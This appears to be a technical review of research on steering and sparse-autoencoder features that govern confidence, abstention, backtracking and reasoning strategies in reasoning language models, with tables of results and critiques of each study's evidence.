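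c = Σ k · P(k), for k from 0 to 9

If the model gives 7 a probability of 0.5, 8 a probability of 0.3 and 9 a probability of 0.2, then c = 3.5 + 2.4 + 1.8 = 7.7.

The confidence vector is the difference between the mean activations for 100 proposals with above-median stated confidence and 100 with below-median confidence, taken at the last token of the added sentence. The commitment vector is the direction described above that separates final proposals from earlier ones. Unlike the confidence vector, it therefore uses information about what the model did next.

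The confidence vector doesn't depend much on how the question is asked. Scales of 1 to 100 and "low", "medium" or "high" ranked the proposals in nearly the same order. Vectors built from five different benchmarks had cosine similarities of at least 0.85.

Stated confidence only weakly predicts whether the model will stop. Its rank correlation with stopping was 0.15 over all proposals and 0.22 within a trace; the highest possible values were just under 0.6. Models sometimes stop while still expressing uncertainty, writing that they have spent long enough on the problem.

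### Two vectors with the same effect on "Wait"

In the unsteered traces, a word such as "Wait" or "But" followed 52 to 62% of mid-trace proposals and under 2% of final ones. Cheng and colleagues therefore measured backtracking by the probability of such a word. They steered at the last token of a proposal to see how this probability changed, and at the last token of the confidence question to see how stated confidence changed. The table shows the best vector of each type for each measure.

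| Model | Vector | Backtracking probability: subtracted / added (points) | Stated confidence: subtracted / added (0–9 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | Confidence | +36 / −22 | −3.5 / +1.2 |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | Commitment | +26 / −30 | −0.5 / +0.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | Confidence | +42 / −22 | −3.3 / +1.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | Commitment | +40 / −24 | −0.6 / +0.6 |
| Distilled Qwen-32B | Confidence | +40 / −34 | −5.2 / +0.9 |
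| Distilled Qwen-32B | Commitment | +43 / −38 | −0.3 / +0.3 |

The confidence vector changes backtracking about as much as the commitment vector, but the commitment vector barely changes stated confidence. This difference in stated confidence looks smaller when the vectors are added because many proposals already score near 9. Among the third of proposals with the lowest initial confidence, adding the confidence vector raised confidence by 1.9 to 2.5 points, compared with 0.4 to 1.2 for the commitment vector.

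The confidence and commitment vectors are nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.028 and a maximum of 0.122 in the layers compared. One possible explanation is that the model first represents its confidence, and later layers use that to choose the next word. Changing the earlier representation would then affect both measures, while changing the later one would affect only the word. The best layers for changing backtracking fit this order in Olmo (23 for confidence, 43 for commitment) and Qwen3-32B (47 and 51), but in the distilled model both vectors worked best at layer 46.

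Cheng and colleagues tested two alternative explanations for the confidence vector's effect on backtracking. The first was that the vector might encode only the probability of "Wait". They built a third vector from proposals where that probability was high or low. It changed backtracking more than either of the other vectors did, but had little effect on stated confidence. The second was that the confidence vector might encode how late in the trace a proposal comes, because confidence tends to rise as the model works. Matching the high- and low-confidence proposals by position removed 83% of the difference in position and kept 89% of the effect on backtracking.

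Neither of these is a random vector of the same length, which would be a useful control because the added vector was as long as the average activation at that layer. But a disturbance that simply makes "Wait" more likely wouldn't explain why adding and subtracting the vector had opposite effects.

Steering can't show whether the model normally uses the confidence vector, so Cheng and colleagues measured how far unsteered activations lay along it and compared this with whether the model stopped. The rank correlation was 0.49 in Olmo and 0.64 in Qwen3-32B, higher than for stated confidence (0.33 and 0.26). In traces with wrong answers, the activations still correlated with stopping (0.36 and 0.58), while stated confidence had almost no relation to it.

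In the distilled model, the correlation was zero, even though steering along the vector worked. The other two models had gone through reinforcement learning, and the researchers suggest testing whether reinforcement learning strengthens the link between confidence and commitment. Three models are too few to tell, and the training method wasn't the only difference, because the distilled model's vector came from GSM8K and the others from AIME.

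### Saving tokens and locking in errors

Cheng and colleagues next applied the vector to every token the model wrote after a proposal. Adding confidence from a mid-trace proposal onward shortened the rest of the trace by an average of 1,323 tokens, and accuracy fell by at most 0.6 points. Subtracting confidence lengthened it by 2,511 tokens, and accuracy changed by between −1.2 and +0.2 points, so the model rarely used the extra tokens to correct a wrong answer.

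These averages use the best strength for each model, and the workable range of strengths is narrow. In Qwen3-32B, adding confidence lowered accuracy by 0.6 points at a strength of 0.25 and by 13.6 points at 0.75. Subtracting it at 0.5 lowered accuracy by 41 points and added almost 20,000 tokens to mid-trace continuations.

The small change in accuracy is the net result of two opposite effects. For problems on which a model had reached both right and wrong answers, the next table shows how often a wrong proposal ended in a right answer and how often a right proposal ended in a wrong one.

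| Model | Wrong to right: unsteered | Wrong to right: confidence added | Right to wrong: unsteered | Right to wrong: confidence added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | 16% | 11% | 7% | 4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 16% | 15% | 12% | 12% |
| Distilled Qwen-32B | 17% | 14% | 9% | 6% |

In Olmo and the distilled model, added confidence preserved the current answer whether or not it was right. If a share q of the proposals are right, the change in accuracy is

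q · (fall in right-to-wrong rate) − (1 − q) · (fall in wrong-to-right rate)

For Olmo, using the unrounded rates, this is 3.3q − 5.4(1 − q) points, which is zero when q is about 0.62. On these problems, adding confidence should raise accuracy if more than about 62% of proposals are right and lower it otherwise. This estimate is rough because it is based on only 133 proposals. Without steering, about five in six wrong proposals still ended in a wrong answer, so stopping early after a wrong proposal usually saves tokens without lowering accuracy.

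In ordinary use, the positions of the proposals aren't known in advance. Cheng and colleagues therefore also steered from the first token at a strength of 0.1, then repeated the experiment with steering delayed until the model had written 5,000 tokens. The changes are averages over five benchmarks.

| Model | From the start: tokens | From the start: accuracy | After 5,000 tokens: tokens | After 5,000 tokens: accuracy |
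|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | −15.2% | −2.3 points | −7.1% | −0.7 points |
| Qwen3-32B | −8.4% | −0.4 points | −3.0% | +0.4 points |
| Distilled Qwen-32B | −20.0% | −1.2 points | −10.4% | −0.7 points |

Olmo's accuracy on AIME 2026 fell from 80.8% to 75.8% when steering began at the start, a difference of six correct answers in 120 attempts. The confidence interval for this change includes zero, but the interval for Olmo's average drop in accuracy across all five benchmarks does not. Cheng and colleagues think that raising confidence too early makes the model commit to early steps it should have reconsidered.

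With the delay, Olmo scored 79.2% on AIME, which fits that explanation. But the distilled model did slightly worse with the delay (58.3%) than without it (60.8%). The delay also leaves any trace shorter than 5,000 tokens unsteered, which includes most GSM8K traces, so some of the recovered accuracy may come from steering less rather than steering later. Starting the steering at the first answer proposal would separate these two effects better. With a correctness probe, steering could add confidence only when the proposal is probably right.

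### Does confidence cause a model to abstain?

A model that isn't sure can also decline to answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) studied this choice in four phases, using 1,000 factual questions with four options each. They tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B and models from DeepSeek and Qwen. The models had to answer with a single number, so the experiments didn't involve reasoning traces.

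In the first phase, the models had to choose an option. The researchers took confidence from the option probabilities, after rescaling them on separate questions to match actual accuracy. GPT-4o got 63.7% right. The second phase added a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o chose it on 56.6% of questions, and its accuracy on the rest rose to 69.1%. Kumaran and colleagues modelled the choice as

P(abstain) = σ(β₀ + β₁ · confidence + β₂ · difficulty)

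Here σ converts a probe's output into a probability. Confidence from the first phase predicted abstention far better than difficulty did. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%.

The third phase tested causation by steering Gemma. The steering vector is the difference between the mean activations on 25 questions with a large confidence margin and 25 with a small one, where the margin is the probability of the best real option minus the probability of abstaining. The steering was weak, at 1.5 to 6% of the average activation's length. Gemma abstained on 28.2% of questions without steering, 66.5% with the strongest push toward low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest push toward high confidence.

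Accuracy on the answered questions fell from 59.2% to 53.7% between those two extremes. From these figures, one can work out what the extra answers were worth:

| Steering | Answered | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toward low confidence | 33.5% | 19.8% | 13.7% |
| Toward high confidence | 93.0% | 49.9% | 43.1% |

Steering toward high confidence raised the share of right answers by 30.1 points and the share of wrong answers by 29.4 points. About 51% of the extra answers were right, not far below the 59% for questions Gemma answered even when steered toward doubt. Steering therefore changed how often the model abstained much more than how well it chose which questions to abstain on.

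Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67% of the steering effect to a shift of confidence from abstaining to the real options, and 26% to a change in how the model turns confidence into a decision. This breakdown is limited evidence about what the vector represents, because with greedy decoding Gemma abstains exactly when abstaining is the most probable option. Any vector that changed the probability gap between abstaining and the best real option would therefore produce much of the effect. The first two phases give better evidence about confidence, because the researchers first measured it without giving the models an option to abstain.

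In the fourth phase, the prompt told the model to abstain if its confidence was below a threshold T. GPT-4o followed the instruction but was too cautious. Leaving out a small term for difficulty, the fitted model puts the point where it was equally likely to answer or abstain at

T = 1.80 · confidence − 97.6

At 80% confidence, this gives a threshold of 46%. A model that followed the instruction exactly would switch at 80%.

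The researchers also prompted each model separately to rate its confidence in its first answer. These ratings distinguished right from wrong answers less well than the option probabilities did, but they still helped predict abstention in all four models. Probes on Gemma's activations just before the answer explained 58% of the variation in the probability-based confidence and 39% of the variation in the ratings, but the probes predicted correctness with an AUC of only 0.59. The activations therefore contained much more information about Gemma's confidence than about whether its answer was correct.

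### Different reasons to abstain

A model may decline to answer for reasons other than low confidence. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, looked for separate directions for ambiguous questions, missing knowledge and unsafe requests. They mainly used Qwen3-4B with reasoning traces, but also ran it without them and tested a small Llama model.

They built each direction from 64 pairs of prompts that differ only in the reason to abstain. For ambiguity, both prompts ask when the film *Casino Royale* came out, but only one specifies the 2006 film. For missing knowledge, one prompt uses a real name and the other an invented one. For safety, one prompt involves a harmful action and the other a harmless one. These pairs gave stronger steering than pairs drawn from unrelated datasets, whose averages also differ in topic and style.

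Adding any of three directions in the middle layers of Qwen3-4B made the model abstain more, including on questions it could have answered. Subtracting any of them made it abstain less. Random directions had no consistent effect. The effects were nearly the same with and without reasoning traces, with correlations of 0.94 for justified abstention and 0.93 for needless abstention.

The directions overlap only a little, with cosine similarities of 0.09 to 0.19 at the most effective layers, but steering along one can still affect the others. Subtracting the ambiguity direction barely changed how often the model refused harmful requests, but the missing-knowledge direction affected both other kinds of abstention. In one example, Itai and colleagues asked the model who played a made-up character in a real film. Without steering, the model wrote in its reasoning that it didn't recall the character.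 When they subtracted the safety direction, it invented an actress and gave her name. Steering intended to reduce needless refusals could therefore also make a model fabricate facts.

### Reading and steering kinds of uncertainty

In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) tried to locate different kinds of uncertainty within the reasoning traces of Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.5-27B and a Magistral model. They distinguished ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty.

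The method starts from lists of words that express uncertainty or certainty. For each word, it estimates which direction in a middle layer's activations would make the model more likely to write that word later. For each of four kinds of uncertain words, it averages their directions and subtracts the average for the matching certain words. It then adjusts the four resulting directions slightly to make them perpendicular, and measures how far each token's activation lies along each one. This requires no labels for right and wrong answers.

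To predict errors, Braun and colleagues multiplied two numbers:

S = A · H̄

A summarizes the four readings taken at the marker that ends the reasoning. H̄ is the entropy of the next-token probabilities, −Σ p ln p, averaged over the trace. Entropy is 0.69 if two tokens each have a probability of 0.5, and 0.33 if their probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1.

Wrong answers tend to have longer traces, so the researchers also compared traces of similar length. Across three models and four benchmarks, the AUC of trace length alone fell from 0.69 to 0.52 in the matched comparison, while that of the U-Space score fell from 0.71 to 0.69. Entropy alone scored 0.66 in the matched comparison. The activations therefore add some information about errors beyond length and next-token probabilities.

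But the four readings don't measure how much uncertainty there is, because A uses only their relative sizes and signs. Multiplying them all by ten leaves A unchanged. The benchmarks also test only the combined score, not whether a passage labelled as conflicting evidence contains conflicting evidence. In an answer about whether Hamlet was left-handed, the label for missing information sensibly falls on the words about what Shakespeare never specified, but the label for ambiguity falls on the word "play", which is harder to justify.

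Braun and colleagues also added the directions during generation and gave examples of the model hesitating over simple questions. These examples show that the directions can cause hedging, but not that the model hedges where it is likely to be wrong.

Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering*, steer the other way, toward confidence, and recompute the direction at every token. At a late layer with activation z, they find the most probable next token and measure how closely z points toward that token's output vector w:

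g = (w·z)² / ‖z‖²

If w = (1, 0) and z = (3, 4), then g = 9/25 = 0.36. Changing z to (4, 3) raises g to 0.64. The method finds the small change to the activation that increases g fastest and takes one step in that direction.

In the main experiments, accuracy rose on all four benchmarks for both Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-3B, which are ordinary assistant models that write short solutions rather than long reasoning traces. The gains ranged from 0.4 points (one question out of 254) to 4.8 points (11 out of 229). Liu and colleagues tuned the steering strength separately for each benchmark.

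The gains are compatible with Cheng and colleagues' results because g measures confidence in the next token, not in an answer. The method strengthens whichever token a late layer already favors. This may prevent slips in the middle of a calculation, but next-token confidence can be high throughout a wrong argument.

### Does steered confidence stay calibrated?

Cheng and colleagues tested stated confidence by steering after the answer was already in the trace. Subtracting the confidence vector lowered the rating by 3.3 to 5.2 points on the 0–9 scale without changing the answer or, therefore, its chance of being right. If the ratings matched accuracy before steering, they can't have matched it afterwards.

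Shifting all of a model's confidence ratings by the same amount can change their calibration while leaving their ranking intact. Suppose half of a model's answers are rated 0.9 and are right 90% of the time, and the other half are rated 0.5 and are right 50% of the time. Subtracting 0.3 from every rating gives 0.6 and 0.2. The AUC is unchanged, but the expected calibration error rises from 0 to 0.3. The same shift would improve calibration in a model that was overconfident by 0.3. To improve calibration by steering, one would have to choose the steering strength by comparing the ratings with accuracy on separate questions.

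When Cheng and colleagues had models rewrite their proposals, adding confidence made the wording firmer and subtracting it made the wording more doubtful. On one AIME problem, unsteered Olmo proposes the right answer, 107, and then writes that the answer might be smaller. With confidence added, it writes "So I'll go with 107" and stops. On an easy GSM8K problem, the distilled model normally states the right total and stops, but with confidence subtracted it returns to the question and starts again. These are individual examples, so they don't show whether hedged answers are wrong more often. Itai and colleagues didn't score correctness.

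Steering seems to add doubt to right and wrong proposals alike. When Cheng and colleagues subtracted confidence, the share of continuations in which Olmo corrected a wrong proposal rose from 16% to 18%, but the share in which it abandoned a right proposal for a wrong answer also rose, from 7% to 9%. For the distilled model, corrections rose from 17% to 19% and new errors from 9% to 13%.

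## Reasoning features found with sparse autoencoders

Most of the steering vectors in the earlier experiments depend on labels. A person, a word list or a model marks where a behavior occurs, and any mistakes affect the vector. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns directions, called features, from unlabeled activations. It may learn tens of thousands of features, so researchers still have to choose the ones related to reasoning, and they disagree mostly about how to choose them.

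### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE rebuilds an activation x from a small number of features. Its encoder computes a value for every feature, and its decoder adds up the features' directions in proportion to those values:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The direction of feature i, written dᵢ, is column i of W_dec. Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, used 65,536 features for activations of 4,096 numbers. With so many features, there are many ways to rebuild the same activation, so training minimizes the error plus a penalty on the feature values:

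loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

Suppose three features point along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (3, 4). The SAE can rebuild it exactly from the first two features, with values 3 and 4, or from the third alone, with value 5. Training penalizes the sum of the values, so it favors the single feature, whose total is 5 rather than 7. If (0.6, 0.8) is the direction of some behavior, the SAE has found that direction without labels.

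The penalty also shrinks the values. With λ = 0.4, the loss is lowest when the single feature has a value of 4.8 instead of 5. Some SAEs avoid this by keeping only the K largest values and setting the rest to zero.

To amplify a feature, Galichin and colleagues add its direction while the model writes:

x′ = x + γ · f_max · dᵢ

Here f_max is the highest value the feature reached in a sample of reasoning traces. This is ordinary steering with a strength of γ · f_max, and the push is the same whether or not the feature is already active. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, instead clamp the feature to a fixed value c and leave the rest of the activation alone, which works out to

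x′ = x + (c − fᵢ)dᵢ

With clamping, a token where the feature is already strong gets a smaller push.

### Features that are active near reasoning words

Galichin and colleagues trained their SAE on layer 19 of the distilled Llama-8B model, using a billion tokens split evenly between chat and reasoning traces. The SAE accounted for 84.2% of the variance in the activations, with about 85 active features per token.

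To find reasoning features, they first compared DeepSeek-R1's traces with reference solutions to the same problems. From the words that R1 used much more often, they chose ten that express uncertainty, reflection or exploration. They then scored each feature by how active it was near those words, from two tokens before to three after:

scoreᵢ = (share near the words) · Hᵢ^0.7 − (share elsewhere)

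A feature's share is its average value divided by the total for all features. H is 1 if the feature responds equally to all ten words and 0 if it responds to only one. For example, a feature with a share of 0.4% near the words and 0.1% elsewhere scores 0.3 if it responds to all ten equally. If it responds to only two of them, H is 0.30 and the score falls to about 0.07.

The researchers inspected the 200 highest-scoring features and judged that 46 of them represented uncertainty, exploration or reflection. They amplified each of the 46 on MATH-500 with γ = 2. Accuracy rose by at least 0.5 points for nine features, fell by up to 4 points for eight, and changed little or fell by at most 2 points for the other 29. They then tested those nine and one feature that shortened traces on three benchmarks. The table gives some of the results, with accuracy based on a majority vote over four responses.

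| Feature amplified | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3%, 12,400 tokens | 93.2%, 3,900 | 50.0%, 7,900 |
| 61104 (uncertainty) | 66.7%, 12,000 | 95.0%, 3,600 | 53.0%, 7,500 |
| 4395 (reflection) | 56.7%, 14,700 | 95.4%, 4,100 | 52.0%, 8,500 |
| 16778 | 56.7%, 14,100 | 94.0%, 4,700 | 51.0%, 9,000 |
| 3942 | 56.7%, 11,100 | 93.0%, 3,400 | 46.5%, 6,700 |

The paper's introduction reports gains of up to 13.4 points and traces up to 20.5% longer, but these come from different features. The 13.4-point gain, on AIME, came from feature 61104, which made traces 3 to 8% shorter. The shortening is odd for an uncertainty feature, since steering toward doubt lengthened traces in the confidence experiments.

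The accuracy gains are weak evidence that steering improves accuracy. The 13.4-point gain on AIME is four problems out of 30. The MATH-500 gains are probably too high because the researchers chose the features for doing well on that benchmark, where chance can easily move a score by a point. They didn't use AIME or GPQA to choose features, and six features improved on both. But all six comparisons use the same unsteered result, so if that score was low by chance, every feature would look good. The changes in length are easier to believe, since features 4395 and 16778 lengthened traces on all three benchmarks.

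Galichin and colleagues also looked for the 46 features in SAEs trained on the base model. They counted a feature as present if some direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it. They found none at first, and only 4% after training the SAEs further on reasoning text. When they continued training on the reasoning model's activations for reasoning text, 51 to 60% appeared. They conclude that the features emerge with reasoning training. However, at least 40% were missing even with the model and type of text in which they first found the features, so the method can easily miss a feature that is present.

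### Features active just before "Wait"

A feature that is active near "Wait" may be reacting to the word instead of helping to produce it. Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* by looking at the token just before "Wait". They used a crosscoder, an SAE that learns one set of features for two models, on the distilled Llama-8B and its base model.

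They measured how much each of the 32,768 features contributed to the probability of "Wait". If setting a feature to zero would lower that probability from 0.30 to 0.22, its contribution is 0.08. They estimated these contributions with the same kind of gradient shortcut that Venhoff and colleagues used to choose layers. They then studied the 50 features that promoted "Wait" most and the 50 that suppressed it most.

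The promoting features were mostly active in backtracking text, on words such as "Wait" and "But". Amplifying them often produced strings of repeated "wait", and the researchers' best guess is that these features simply help produce that word. The suppressing features were more varied. Some were active near the end of a trace, for example on the final answer to a math problem. On a problem about three primes that sum to 100, steering with individual features made the model return to its initial approach, recall unrelated facts, repeat that it didn't know, or conclude.

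The researchers tested four features on 100 MATH-500 problems. They steered only the first 100 tokens of each trace because steering the whole trace degraded it. Accuracy without steering was 81%.

| Feature amplified | Normal effect on "Wait" | Accuracy | Change in median length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 188 | Suppresses | 84% | +28% |
| 744 | Suppresses | 81% | +39% |
| 25929 | Suppresses | 79% | +21% |
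| 31748 | Promotes | 61% | +45% |

All four features made traces longer, including the three that normally suppress "Wait", so the extra length may have come from perturbing the activations, whatever the feature. At the strength used, the added vector's norm was 1.5 times that of the activation. Steering with a random vector of the same norm would help test this explanation.

Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, give another reason to suspect disturbance. They suppressed the three SAE features that were most active overall in the distilled Qwen-7B, chosen without regard to reflection. Suppressing one of them made traces longer and more repetitive, with more reflective phrases, and suppressing any of them damaged the math formatting. More tokens and more uses of "Wait" can therefore be signs that the model isn't working properly.

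### One activation for each step

Many features in a token-level SAE represent spelling, punctuation and particular words. RISE, the method in *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, instead trains an SAE on one activation per reasoning step, taken at the paragraph break. The main experiments used the distilled Qwen-1.5B's answers to 500 MATH problems and an SAE with only 2,048 features. Researchers have also used small SAEs like this one to build a taxonomy of reasoning steps for comparing models.

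The SAE learned without labels, so the researchers used GPT-5 to label each step as reflection, backtracking or other, and recorded which features were most active for each label. They dropped features that were strongly active for several behaviors and averaged the remaining reflection features into one vector w of length 1. The reflection and backtracking features were close together and clearly separate from the features for other steps.

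During generation, they changed the component along w at each paragraph break:

h′ = h − αw(w·h)

On AIME 2025, traces averaged 90.5 reflection steps without steering, 58.6 with the strongest suppression, and 166.9 with the strongest amplification. The vectors also worked on other kinds of questions. On GPQA Diamond, amplification raised the number of backtracking steps from 11.8 to 20.3, and suppression lowered it to 6.5.

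The researchers found the confidence vector without behavior labels. They searched for a combination of SAE features that, when added to the activation, minimized the entropy of the next-token probabilities, and kept the features with the highest weights. Steering with the resulting vector cut reflection on AIME 2025 from 90.5 steps to 33.8 and backtracking from 35.5 to 5.9. Accuracy fell from 23.3% to 20.0%, a difference of one problem. They also combined three confidence vectors with weights learned for each problem, and reported up to 4.7 points higher accuracy and 13.7% fewer tokens.

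These experiments edited the last layer's output, which the model uses only to compute probabilities for the next word. RISE therefore works entirely by changing which word begins the next paragraph. This can redirect a whole trace, but it doesn't show that the vector represents reflection in the model's earlier computation. "Confidence" here also means confidence about the next word, so in a model that often begins paragraphs with "Wait", making that word less likely is one way to change confidence.

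Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation*, tried to isolate what each step adds to the solution. Their encoder and decoder both receive the earlier steps, so the sparse features only need to hold what is new in the current step. They built versions from two small ordinary models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, and trained probes on the features.

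| Features read by the probe | Correct step, GSM8K | Correct step, MATH-500 | Logical step, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (simple baseline) | 70.5% | 70.7% | 55.1% |
| Token-level SAE, combined over the step | 74.4% | 86.9% | 67.4% |
| Step-level SAE, Qwen | 78.6% | 82.7% | 76.6% |
| Step-level SAE, Llama | 80.6% | 86.2% | 71.9% |

The step-level features were better for judging whether a step was logical, but not for correctness on MATH-500. They also predicted a step's length very accurately, as expected, because the decoder has to reconstruct the step from them. The encoder reads the finished step, so the experiment can't confirm Yang and colleagues' suggestion that language models have some information about whether a step is correct before writing it.

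### Choosing features for named strategies

Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, chose features by what they make the model do. Their method, SAE-Steering, targets five strategies: restating the problem, planning, backtracking, verifying by another method and exploring a hypothesis. They trained SAEs on the last layer of the distilled Llama-8B and Qwen3-8B, and chose features in two stages:

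- They multiplied each feature's direction by the matrix that turns activations into logits. A feature passed if its ten most strengthened tokens included at least two keywords for the strategy, each strengthened by more than a set amount. This left 143 features for Llama and 357 for Qwen.
- They steered with each remaining feature on 50 partly written AIME solutions. GPT-4o judged whether the next 512 tokens showed the strategy more clearly than an unsteered continuation did. The feature with the highest success rate became the steering vector.

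For the final test, three model judges voted on new problems. The table gives average success rates over both models and all five strategies.

| Method | AIME 2024 and 2025 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Raising the logits of strategy keywords | 41% | 49% |
| Difference-of-means vector | 62% | 72% |
| SAE-Steering | 76% | 87% |

For backtracking on AIME, the advantage over ordinary steering vectors was only 2 points in Llama (69% against 67%) but 23 in Qwen (78% against 55%). Some of the advantage may come from the selection procedure, since Fang and colleagues tried many features and kept the best, while averaging labelled examples gives a single vector per layer.

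The choice of features matters. When Fang and colleagues used Galichin and colleagues' score to pick the same number of features, only 33% of the Llama features and 27% of the Qwen features could induce a strategy, compared with 61% and 52% for their own first stage. Outside reasoning, Jørgensen and Hansen found that SAEs did much better on a benchmark for steering models toward particular topics when they chose features with labelled data, though prompting still worked better.

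Fang and colleagues argue that their features do more than promote keywords, because raising the keywords' logits alone works much less well. In one example, raising the logit of "another" made the model write "m=another value" and continue as before, while the SAE feature made it try a different approach. But adding a fixed vector after the last layer also only changes the logits, as with Eisenstadt and colleagues' progress vector. The comparison therefore shows that adjusting logits across the whole vocabulary works better than raising those of a few keywords. Better evidence is that features from earlier layers of Qwen3-8B, beyond layer 20, also controlled the strategies well.

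The researchers then tried to correct wrong answers. They added "wait" to the end of a failed trace and used a trained classifier to choose a strategy for the steered continuation. The table shows how many wrong answers became right.

| Model and benchmark | "Wait" alone | With a difference-of-means vector | With SAE-Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B, MATH-500 | 21% | 22% | 33% |
| Llama-8B, AIME 2025 | 1% | 2% | 6% |
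| Llama-8B, GPQA | 6% | 9% | 12% |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 18% | 21% | 24% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 7% | 8% | 14% |
| Qwen3-8B, GPQA | 5% | 8% | 12% |

On average, SAE-Steering corrected a share of wrong answers 7 percentage points higher than "wait" alone did. This is the 7% improvement in accuracy reported in the abstract, but it applies only to answers that were already wrong. If a model gets 90% of problems right, correcting another 7% of its errors raises overall accuracy by 0.7 points. If steering made 1% of the right answers wrong, that would lower it by 0.9 points. Using the method in practice would require knowing which answers to continue from, perhaps with a correctness probe.

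### Do the features detect reasoning or its vocabulary?

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, argue that SAEs tend to find words that accompany reasoning instead of the reasoning itself. They begin with a simplified model of an activation during reasoning:

h = a·v₁ + b·g

The direction v₁ represents a stable cue, such as the word "wait", and the vector g represents everything that varies between traces. The vector g is random, spread evenly over k − 1 directions perpendicular to v₁, with an average squared length of 1.

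Now suppose the SAE has one feature for each direction. The sparsity penalty lowers every value by λ/2 and sets anything smaller than that to zero. Take a = b = 1, λ = 0.4 and 100 directions for the varied content. The cue falls from 1 to 0.8. The content is just as large in total, but each of its 100 values is typically about 0.1, so nearly all of them become zero. Ma and colleagues prove that the expected squared length of the surviving content is at most

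b² · √(2/π) · e^(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√(k − 1) / (2b)

In the example, u = 2 and the bound is 0.054, so at most about 5% of the content's squared length remains, compared with 64% of the cue's. With 400 directions, less than 0.01% of the content's squared length would remain.

The theorem depends heavily on assuming that the cue is the only thing reasoning traces share. If their activations also shared a direction for having noticed an error, an SAE could keep that direction as easily as the cue. The problem also doesn't depend on sparsity. Because g averages to zero, the average of h is a·v₁, so a difference-of-means vector would also contain only the cue. Ma and colleagues present the theorem as motivation for their experiments, which are stronger evidence.

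#### Inserting words and writing counterexamples

Ma and colleagues define a genuine reasoning feature as one that is much more active on reasoning than on other text, stays inactive on non-reasoning text that merely contains reasoning phrases, and stays active on reworded reasoning.

The study tested 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. In each, it compared 64-token pieces of reasoning text and ordinary web text, and kept the 100 features whose highest activation differed most between the two. It then inserted into the web text a few of the words or short phrases that activate each feature most strongly. Between 45% and 90% of the features became more active.

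That range counts any increase of at least 0.2 standard deviations, using whichever way of inserting words had the largest effect. In the main results, 23 to 66% of features showed a large effect (at least 0.8 standard deviations). For the distilled Llama-8B, the only reasoning model they tested, 46% of features did on one dataset and 25% on the other.

Inserted words didn't explain the remaining features, so Ma and colleagues tried to find counterexamples for up to 20 of them in each combination. Gemini 3 Pro guessed what a feature detected, then wrote two kinds of test:

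- text without reasoning that should activate the feature to more than half its maximum
- rewordings of reasoning that should reduce it to under 5% of its maximum.

It had up to ten rounds to succeed. None of the 248 features in the main results passed. Many activated on phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

This is a demanding test. A language model searching for exceptions can show that a feature is imperfect, but not how often it is wrong in ordinary traces. Testing features for simpler concepts, such as a programming language, in the same way would show how hard the test is to pass. The short pieces of text are another limitation, because backtracking means leaving an approach that may have taken hundreds of tokens, and a 64-token piece may contain little of the backtracking besides "Wait".

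Most of the evidence also comes from models without reasoning training. Only 40 of the 248 features came from a model with such training, the distilled Llama-8B. Gemini classified a smaller share of these as false leads with high confidence (33 of 40) than of the features from the other models (203 of 208).

#### The steering test

Ma and colleagues also amplified three features in Gemma-3-12B-Instruct, an ordinary assistant model.

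| Feature amplified | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

Amplifying feature 1053 reduced the GPQA score by 24 points to 13.6%, although the abstract describes these changes as minimal. Guessing among four options would give about 25%, so the model probably often failed to give a usable answer. The experiment used γ = 2, a strength Galichin and colleagues had tuned for a different model. Testing three features at one strength can't show that amplifying such features never helps, and Ma and colleagues treat the experiment as supplementary.

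### Which positive results the challenge affects

The challenge applies most directly to features chosen by comparing reasoning with other text. Ma and colleagues include in this group the features from *Feature Extraction and Steering for Enhanced Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Li and colleagues used SAE features from ordinary chains of thought to improve reasoning. They also report improvements from directions computed without an SAE, so steering can improve reasoning even if no SAE feature detects it.

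This challenge also weakens Galichin and colleagues' interpretation of their 46 features. Ma and colleagues used the same SAE for the distilled Llama-8B, but they chose different candidates by comparing reasoning with web text, and didn't specifically test the 46. Still, Galichin and colleagues selected features that were active near ten words, so some may detect little more than those words. An obvious next test would be to insert the words into other text and to reword the traces. The challenge doesn't undermine the separate finding that steering produces longer traces.

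The concern applies to the features that promote "Wait", as Troitskii and colleagues partly acknowledge. The features that suppress it are less likely to be simple detectors for the word, but the evidence on what they do comes mainly from a single problem. RISE and SAE-Steering are mostly about control, and show that certain directions change how often a model reflects or which strategy it follows. A direction can do this even if it represents only a word. Chang and colleagues found that adding "Wait" can be enough to make a model find a real error. The challenge instead casts doubt on the further claim that these directions encode the strategies themselves.

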